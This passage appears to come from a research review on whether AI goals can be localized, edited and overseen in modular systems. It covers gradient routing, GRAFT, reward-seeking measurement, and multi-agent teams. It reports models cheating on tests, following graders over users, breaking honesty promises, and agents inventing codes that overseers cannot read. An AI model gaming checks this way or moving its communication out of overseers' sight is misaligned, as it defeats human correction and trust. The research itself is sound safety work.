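Researchers have mostly tested durability by deleting a module and trying to bring the knowledge back. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model at biology. This took 92 million tokens of biology for both the masked model and the model with the broad filter, but only 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that their model resisted relearning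 the Harry Potter books, while fewer than ten training steps undid a conventional method of removing that knowledge.

These are good results, but someone could still obtain the knowledge. Roland and colleagues assumed an attacker with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that more tokens would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could also get around their method by pasting the missing facts into a prompt.

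Overseers also need to know whether modules keep their separate functions while they are still attached and training continues. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on examples of good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or erode the separation, and they list instruction tuning as a problem to solve. For example, a conversation about vaccines teaches a model some virology and also how to answer politely. If developers train the whole network on it, the core may learn some virology. If they train only the virology module, deleting that module may make the model less polite.

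EMO provides a small piece of evidence. The researchers took out a quarter of its experts, fine-tuned them separately and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the experts had on their own. Engineers can therefore update one group of experts without badly damaging the rest, though some of the benefit depended on the experts working alone.

These methods are still at the research stage. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models. The researchers tested how well models trained with GRAM predict text, but not whether those models can help someone carry out a dangerous task.

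### Why a goal is harder to label

In nearly all these experiments, researchers isolated knowledge that they could point to in the data. A paper on viruses is recognizably about viruses, and an article's title identifies the source of its facts. Even EMO, which uses no subject labels, relies on documents tending to stay on one subject.

A document or an action has no such mark to show the goal behind it. The label "flight booking" would send the trip assistant's bookings to the same module whether the assistant was looking for low prices or favouring one airline.

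A goal can also influence every subject a model deals with. In Ghosal and colleagues' design, whatever many sources reinforce tends to end up in the shared neurons. By the same reasoning, a general aim, such as pleasing whoever gives the rewards, would probably end up there too, and deleting the virology module would not remove it. Cloud and colleagues similarly note, in discussing entanglement, that a wide range of training objectives may reinforce the same behaviour.

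Isolating behaviour that people can recognize is more promising. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), deleting a designated component nearly eliminated a model's cheating on programming tasks. But the method requires someone to know what cheating looks like and to catch enough examples of it.

Absorption could help with the rest, since a few clear cases might draw similar ones into the same module. For the trip assistant, the company would need some bookings in which a preference for one airline, rather than price or timing, clearly decided the choice. But it would look for such bookings only if it already suspected the preference.

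## Are a model's goals found in any one place?

A skill is easy to mistake for a goal. If an engineer deletes part of the trip assistant and it stops booking flights on one airline, the assistant may have lost its preference for that airline, or only its ability to use the airline's website.

Cloud and colleagues informally distinguish capabilities from dispositions. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting a red tile and working out the shortest path to it. A disposition is the other processing that determines the behaviour, such as a component receiving the paths to a red tile and a blue tile and choosing the red one. An overseer who wants to change a model's goal is looking for a disposition.

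Good evidence that a part holds a goal would therefore have to show that changing the part changes what the system pursues but leaves its skills intact, so the trip assistant still plans competent trips. The change would also have to hold in new situations, because otherwise the engineer may only have altered a habit specific to the situations used to find the part.

Cloud and colleagues expect capabilities to be hard to separate, since a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. They think the disposition to hack might be easier to isolate during training, but that removing it could cause problems because the remaining parts would have to handle situations that the removed part used to handle, which they weren't trained to do. Ordinary retraining could fix these problems but might also change the model's disposition again.

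### Two aims in a small grid

Cloud and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an aim can be removed, using a very small agent. It moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost in random places. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 moves. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond.

Deliberate limits on supervision made the problem difficult. Each of the two squares had a fixed probability of being under oversight, and the agent's input showed whether it was. If the agent reached a square without oversight, the training data recorded only that it had reached one of the two squares, but not which one. The setup imitates an AI system that can tell when people are able to check its work.

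The network had one expert for diamonds, another for ghosts, and a gate that produced a number γ between 0 and 1:

combined output = γ × (diamond expert) + (1 − γ) × (ghost expert)

A final layer turned this into probabilities for the four possible moves. The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn a reward, and they rewarded both squares equally. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond expert learned from the route, and the gate learned to favour that expert. They did the same with the ghost expert when the agent reached a ghost under oversight. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they set γ to 1, which removed the ghost expert.

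The researchers compared this with two ordinary uses of the same information. One agent got a penalty for reaching a ghost under oversight and a reward for reaching any other square. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to unsupervised ghosts whenever they were closer than the diamond. Another agent learned only from episodes whose outcome the researchers knew. When oversight was below 40%, it never learned to go to the diamond reliably, however long it trained.

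The agent with the removable expert did much better when oversight was scarce. It had some success with 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the other two with six times as much. Reliable specialization required both the gate and the routing. Without a working gate, the experts began to specialize but on average lost their specialties later, and the gate alone didn't make them specialize reliably.

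This meets the first criterion, because adjusting one setting changed where the agent went. The effect also held on 512 new random grids, including on squares without oversight, although the grids were only new layouts of the same tiny world.

The result is less clear for skills. Each expert received the whole grid, and the two shared only the final layer, so each probably learned to navigate separately. If so, removing the ghost expert removed both an aim and the skill that served it, and the agent could still navigate because the diamond expert had its own copy of that skill. A large model wouldn't have room for a separate copy of every skill for every aim.

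The edited agent almost never headed for a ghost alone, but it walked into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting its pull towards ghosts had not made it avoid them. Similarly, deleting the trip assistant's preference for one airline would not make it care about price. An agent trained on a random sample of episodes with every outcome visible eventually scored higher, though at 10% oversight it needed three to four times as much training to match the routed agent's performance.

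### Cheating in larger models

A larger test followed in 2026. The method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, called GRAFT, freezes a finished language model's parameters and adds two groups of neurons, "retain" and "forget". When a monitor flags an attempt to cheat during training, only the forget neurons learn from it. Both groups learn from everything else. Some of the time, the researchers train the retain neurons alone so that the model can work without the forget neurons, which they delete at the end.

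In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved number puzzles, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. It had to return both a solution and the program that tested it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that accepts any solution, dropping the rule that each number must be used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind.

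| Method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | About 26%, by dropping the rule |
| Two groups of neurons without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | Almost none |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher after GRAFT than before training. So it had kept useful skills while losing an unwanted tendency.

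The researchers suggest that the model had little to gain from two of the three kinds of cheating because it already had an easy way to cheat. Those two never became common during training, so there was hardly any undetected cheating for the forget neurons to absorb. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the forget neurons had gathered all three kinds.

Six toy tasks with a much smaller model provide better evidence on this point. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding a word like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", and a penalized model learned to use it consistently. In some of the tasks, undetected cheating continued throughout training with GRAFT, but deleting the forget neurons still suppressed it. The researchers aren't sure why, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

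They also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate recorded programming work, half of which involved cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When they gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat, it never did. The original model cheated on about 30% of these tasks, as did a model trained only on the honest examples. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80%.

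This is impressive on the criterion of new situations, because the prompt pushed the model towards the behaviour the researchers had removed. They point out that developers may not want a model that ignores instructions in this way. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly. The researchers trained only one model with each method.

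GRAFT can also remove skills along with the cheating, because both groups of neurons learn from honest work. In two of the toy tasks, performance fell almost to zero when the researchers skipped separate training for the retain neurons.

### Looking for a goal that nobody placed

The researchers in these experiments chose in advance where in the model a goal would go, but an overseer of an ordinary model would have to find out where a goal had formed during training, if it had formed in any one place.

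John Wentworth proposed a way to use such a discovery in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a capable AI system contains a general search process, which can look for ways to reach many different goals, and that the system has internal concepts matching human ones. Engineers would then take three steps:

1. Find the system's concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
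2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This would avoid training the right goal into the system and hoping the system had learned it. People would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth didn't think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence. He also expected engineers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming.

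Critics replied that efficient search uses many shortcuts that suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with specialized rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those rules would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. And if a system considered only ten plans and picked the best, its behaviour would depend mostly on whatever process selected those ten, as with the trip planner that never proposes certain airlines.

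Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people can take on very different tasks at work, from finding housing for 13 people to shipping books abroad, which suggests that human minds contain a search process that can be redirected. The search might call itself to solve smaller problems, and to redirect it, engineers would have to change only the goal of the outermost call. A critic accepted that a trained system could have this structure but expected real systems to be more specialized.

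Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal in a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and another goal. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, was right 82% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. The network seemed to have two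 goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

About halfway through the network, the activity consisted of 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the real cheese.

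But the researchers could redirect it only partly, and places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. They measured control by the typical probability of each correct step towards a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

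It is also doubtful that these edits changed the network's goal. The channels show where the cheese is, so editing them may only have misinformed the network about the cheese's location. In another test, the researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity. The network became less likely to go to the cheese, but it often acted as if it could no longer perceive the cheese. As in the gamble for a prize, it is unclear whether beliefs or values explain the behavior. An overseer could steer this network well without finding whatever made it seek cheese.

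### Directions that run through a network

The difference that Mini and colleagues subtracted is a direction in the network's activity, like the ones Saha and colleagues used to separate tasks. Researchers find directions for character traits in language models in much the same way:

direction = (average activity when the trait is present) − (average activity when it is absent)

Adding the direction to the model's activity should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. In the maze network, each direction worked only one way. Subtracting the cheese direction weakened the pull of the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a direction for the top-right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. These results suggest that neither goal has a simple strength setting, since such a goal should respond to both adding and subtracting.

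Deleting a module removes its parameters, whereas removing a direction takes away one signal that many neurons share but leaves every neuron and connection intact. In a language model, the layers read from and add to a common list of numbers, and a direction in that list can carry a signal between many layers. Blocking the signal at one layer leaves in place the parts that produce it and respond to it, so a later layer might produce it again, and further training could create another route for it. However, an overseer can look for a direction in a finished model, while the modules in GRAFT exist only because researchers planned them before training.

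The GRAFT experiments compared the two. In preventative steering, a technique from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on character traits, researchers add the direction for an unwanted trait during training and stop adding it afterwards. They hope the model won't learn to produce the trait itself if the direction already supplies it. On the number puzzles, a direction for cheating reduced what the model learned about cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. This doesn't prove that modules work better in general, because the researchers computed the direction before reinforcement learning began, while the forget neurons could keep adapting to the kinds of cheating that appeared.

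*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and concludes that it is still unclear whether they can deal with the most serious failures. It also urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A direction may track something without affecting behaviour, as in Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks.

### An aim that grew during training

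During reinforcement learning, developers use an automated grader to score a language model's work. They hope the model will learn to do what users and developers want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. A model with either goal would look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart without locating anything in the network. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

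gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

Here R is the share of programs written in style A. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it ignores both. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had trained to please a particular party. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

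They then tested snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader on average, though the trend varied in strength. Preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a more worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but had to break the promise to finish its task. An early snapshot broke it 40% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% if they had said that it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

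Reward-seeking of this kind looks like a single, general aim whose specifics depend on the model's beliefs. Changing the late snapshot's beliefs about the grader redirected its behaviour, much as a new signal redirected Togelius's robot. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used a similar method to build a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find. They gave the model beliefs about what automated graders prefer, and it began to act on them. So an auditor may be able to expose an aim by changing a model's beliefs and watching what it does, without knowing where the aim is stored.

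There is also some evidence of an internal signal. Højmark and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and did so more strongly as training went on. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The representation therefore affected behaviour, but the lower reward could mean either that the model cheated less or that it did its tasks less well.

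Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between contexts within one model. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training, so their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification.

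### One goal or many tendencies?

Two views of a model's goals each fit part of this evidence. In one, a goal is a compact part of the model that it uses in many situations, so an overseer could edit it. In the other, "the model's goal" is a summary of many tendencies that particular situations activate. Alexander Turner, who supervised Cloud and colleagues' grid-world work, said in a talk that the trained agent had "two shards", one for each expert. Mini and colleagues also suggest that trained networks may be best understood as pursuing several goals that depend on context.

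The two pictures make different predictions:

| | A compact goal | Many tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one part | Redirects the model in most situations | Works in some situations and fails in others |
| Changing the situation | Changes the model's methods more than its aim | Often changes which aim it follows |
| Training in one narrow setting | Can change behaviour widely | Mostly changes behaviour in that setting |

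The evidence on narrow training is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models trained to cheat also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. In their own tests, an open OpenAI model that had learned to cheat was far more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original model, with an average gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33. These preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, had nothing to do with cheating, so training had apparently changed something the model used widely.

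Training meant to improve a model's behaviour can have narrow effects. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that such training may teach a model what earns reward in particular settings without changing what it prefers. The change in behaviour would then be narrow even if the model had one compact aim, such as pleasing the grader. This makes the effects of training hard to predict. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

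Some tendencies may spread further than others through a model's behaviour because they are useful in many settings. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking because paying attention to the grader helps with almost any task. Politeness learned from a few kinds of conversation doesn't have this advantage. If this is right, the most widespread aims could be ones that nobody chose.

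Even a general aim may not be located in one place. The maze network represented the cheese's location in at least eleven channels and in other places that the researchers didn't find. Similarly, a language model could pursue approval in every task through many separate circuits, so an overseer who disabled one might see little change.

An engineer could test whether the trip assistant's preference for one airline is a single compact preference or several separate tendencies. The engineer would use only flight bookings to find a direction or group of neurons linked to the preference, weaken it, and then check tasks not used in the search, such as choosing hotels or rebooking a stranded traveller. If the assistant planned as well as before and no longer favoured the airline in any task, that would be good evidence of a compact preference. If it booked flights fairly but still chose hotels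 in the airline's loyalty scheme, the edit would have reached only one of several tendencies.

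## Does checking each part add up to checking the whole?

Even if the engineer runs that test, removes the airline preference completely and checks every other part of the trip assistant, the assistant could still do things nobody wanted, because parts that work correctly on their own can combine badly. Software engineers use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning to work out when checking the parts is enough.

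### Promises that fit together

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers specify a guarantee about each part's results that must hold whenever its inputs meet stated conditions. They check that each part satisfies its guarantee and that the other parts' guarantees ensure those conditions.

For example, the trip assistant's payment module might be guaranteed never to spend more than $1,000 on a trip, provided every price it receives is the full price in dollars. A second module looks up fares and is guaranteed to report them in dollars. Both pass their tests. But the second guarantee doesn't cover taxes, so the module may report a fare of $950 that carries another $120 in tax. The payment module approves the booking and the company pays $1,070, although neither guarantee was broken. An engineer who compared the two guarantees could have found the gap before anyone booked a trip.

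Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) state the basic rule in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. If one part has a safety property whenever an assumption A holds, and the other part always makes A true, then the two together have the property. They applied the rule to a plane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. Standard tools can analyse the controller, so the researchers used them to find the least demanding condition on the network's estimates that would keep the plane on the taxiway.

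They couldn't prove that the network meets this condition, because it is too large to analyse fully and nobody can model every change in the light that might affect the camera. Learned parts also rarely come with promises, because developers train them on examples, usually without writing down requirements. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out that developers need machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour as ordinary software. An evaluator should come with a promise that it gives good trips high scores, but a company that could define a good trip exactly wouldn't need to train an evaluator.

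Păsăreanu and colleagues instead propose monitoring the network's estimates while the plane is moving and checking them against the condition. The plane needs the network because its true position is usually unavailable. The monitor lacks that position too, so it has to be stricter than a monitor that had it.

Promises are easier to write for some actions of language-model agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep refunds within an authorized limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorizations. A program can check that promise from a record of the agent's actions, but it couldn't check in the same way whether the agent was trying to help the customer.

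### Small risks that add up

Engineers can often promise only that a learned part will probably behave well. Suppose a checker approves any step that has at most a 1% risk of causing serious harm, and a plan has six steps that each carry exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that all six steps go safely is 0.99⁶, or about 0.941. The plan's total risk is therefore about 5.9%, even though every step met the checker's limit. A plan with 100 such steps would have a 63% risk. To keep the six-step plan's total risk at 1%, the checker would have to limit each step to about 0.17%.

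The risks may not be independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that doesn't assume independence. However the steps are connected, the total risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 6% for six steps at 1% each. The total could be as low as 1% if a single hidden fault would make all six steps fail together.

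Independence matters much more when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same plans. Copies of a single language model with the same inputs may be closer to missing the same plans. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that used either one shared number or nine different ones to choose between services. In two of the models, agents chose each service about as often with the shared number as with different ones, but the groups' results differed markedly, which tests of one agent at a time would not have shown.

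The calculation also assumes that a step is as safe within the plan as it was when tested alone. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports on tasks that language models had solved three times out of three. When the researchers combined several of these tasks, accuracy fell on every set except two that needed little reasoning.

Some dangers don't exist in any single part. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. For instance, one module of the trip assistant might know a traveller's home address and another the dates of the trip. Combined, these facts reveal which house will be empty and when. Separate checks therefore can't guarantee that the whole is safe unless someone also considers what the parts can do together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) mentions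 a familiar case, in which an agent that reads outside content also has powerful tools. An instruction hidden in a web page does little harm if the agent can only summarize pages, but it could cause financial losses if the agent can also make payments.

### Parts that depend on each other's mistakes

Sculley and colleagues at Google warned in 2015 that replacing one part of a machine-learning system with a more accurate one often doesn't improve the whole, though engineers normally expect it to. They summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

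Sculley and colleagues describe a case in which a model takes its input from an earlier model that is consistently wrong, and learns to compensate for the error. Suppose one model always underestimates flight delays by 20 minutes. A second model, which chooses connections, learns to allow an extra 20 minutes. If an engineer then corrects the first model, the second will keep adding the 20 minutes and reject connections that travellers could easily make. Sculley and colleagues also describe chains of models that correct one another until improving any single one makes the system worse. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old input until engineers have fully checked the new one, though the copy may become out of date.

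An overseer could run into the same problem when correcting a goal. If the trip assistant's planner had learned to compensate for a biased evaluator, repairing the evaluator might bias the assistant in the opposite direction, because the planner would still compensate for the old bias.

Systems built from language models have similar problems even when nobody has trained the parts together. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), researchers gave each stage of a chip-design process to the model that had scored best at that stage. The later stages did no better or got worse, and one did worse than in any version that used a single model throughout. The researchers think one model's output didn't always suit the next.

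In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy modular systems lose at their interfaces. They divided mathematics problems into stages and let each stage see only the previous stage's output. With four stages, the model gemma-3-12B solved 15% of the problems. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% when it worked in a single step.

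The first stage's instructions were to list the numbers in the problem and what had to be found. It could do this correctly and still leave out how the numbers were related, which the later stages needed. In a three-stage version, telling one stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services recommends restricting what each component can see, but this result shows that designers then have to know in advance what each component will need.

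### Teams of AI agents

The strongest recent evidence that safe parts can make a less safe whole comes from studies of teams of language-model agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found the problem but not its cause. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) built on that work and compared teams of nine agents with single agents running the same model.

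In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. So the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

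In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight pieces and gave each to a coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. A second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how its model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaves on another task.

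Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer harmful results. When they did notice one, they were less likely to try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where most of the gap has another explanation. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than controlling them and relied on a language model to identify them in the transcripts.

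The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager named a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across five models.

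| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, and even the combination closed only about two thirds of the gap. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious about their own pieces, since it didn't lead them to test the whole program more often.

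The safety lead helped on the sepsis task because it could look at the whole program and change any part of it. Strict boundaries between modules would limit that access. This finding may not apply to every AI team, since all the models came from Anthropic and the tasks were designed to put safety in conflict with another goal.

The agents in those teams at least had shared goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings tested, teams whose agents could exchange messages generally did worse than a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

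In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30% with messages and 7% without them. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Which fix worked depended on the setting. For the computing budget, adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. In the clinic, more explicit instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at booking urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents belonging to different people often won't have a leader or shared instructions. In that case, nobody may be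 responsible for checking the whole.

### Can people read the messages?

Systems built from separate agents have an advantage over a single network because the agents exchange messages in ordinary language, whereas the network's parts exchange numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, could study diffusion of responsibility only because they had transcripts to read.

But reading a message doesn't tell an overseer what effect it had. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three ways communication can fail: the format may lose information, the sender may leave out something relevant, or the recipient may not use what it receives. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47% to 67%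 of cases did the text that agent was working from include the request, because agents often ordered before new messages had reached them. An overseer who saw the request in the message log could easily assume the agent had considered it.

When the researchers reran Opus 5 teams' failed attempts and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without this rule. But clear messages can still be false, and in more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, at least one agent made a claim about a person without evidence. A language model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

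Agents may also stop using ordinary language. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments. They wrote in English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but developed codes when they had only 150 and could discuss their methods between rounds. One pair used "@L12gA" to mean a gentle tone near all six sides of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

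These agents needed shorter messages, and nobody had given them a reason to hide anything. A developer who wants to reduce costs could accidentally create the same pressure to shorten messages. Two weaker models didn't invent codes, although one of them could partly learn a code that a stronger model had developed. An overseer might be able to decode such messages by reading the discussions between rounds. That would be harder if the code came from training, since there might be no discussion to read.

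The agents in *GlossoGen* adapted during a conversation, without any change to their parameters. Training agents together could change their language more deeply. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an older experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents learned to communicate in human language, but their language drifted substantially when they were then trained on a reward for completing a task. *Xeno-Interpretability* also warns that messages could stay grammatical while their meaning came to depend on internal states that people can't see.

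There seems to be little direct evidence about today's large language models trained as teams. The closest evidence comes from the reasoning that single models write before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that if training rewards only correct final answers, this reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language, for the same reason that an interface inside a network can become scrambled. Training on written examples of reasoning limits the drift. They also found that separate training runs on the same model and data produced different kinds of drift, so a closely related model might not be able to interpret the reasoning either.

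Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes changes in the answers, so a model that only became more certain of correct answers would count as drifting. The proof therefore doesn't show how much performance developers would have to give up to keep reasoning readable.

Other results are more hopeful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that this kind of training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, though the improvement often stops or reverses as training continues. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training meant to restore monitorability when a model's reasoning has become hard to monitor.

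Developers may also give up text for speed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that some systems now pass a model's internal state directly to another model, which carries more information but leaves outsiders no text to read. The benefit over text isn't always clear. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers trained such a channel but left a matched comparison with text for future work.

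*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents use words in the same way. Agents describe the same events and can then base decisions only on the terms they applied consistently. This restriction reduced disagreements by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Repeating the test can detect drift in how agents use words. But two agents whose usage drifted in the same way would still agree with each other, so an overseer would need people to take the same test.
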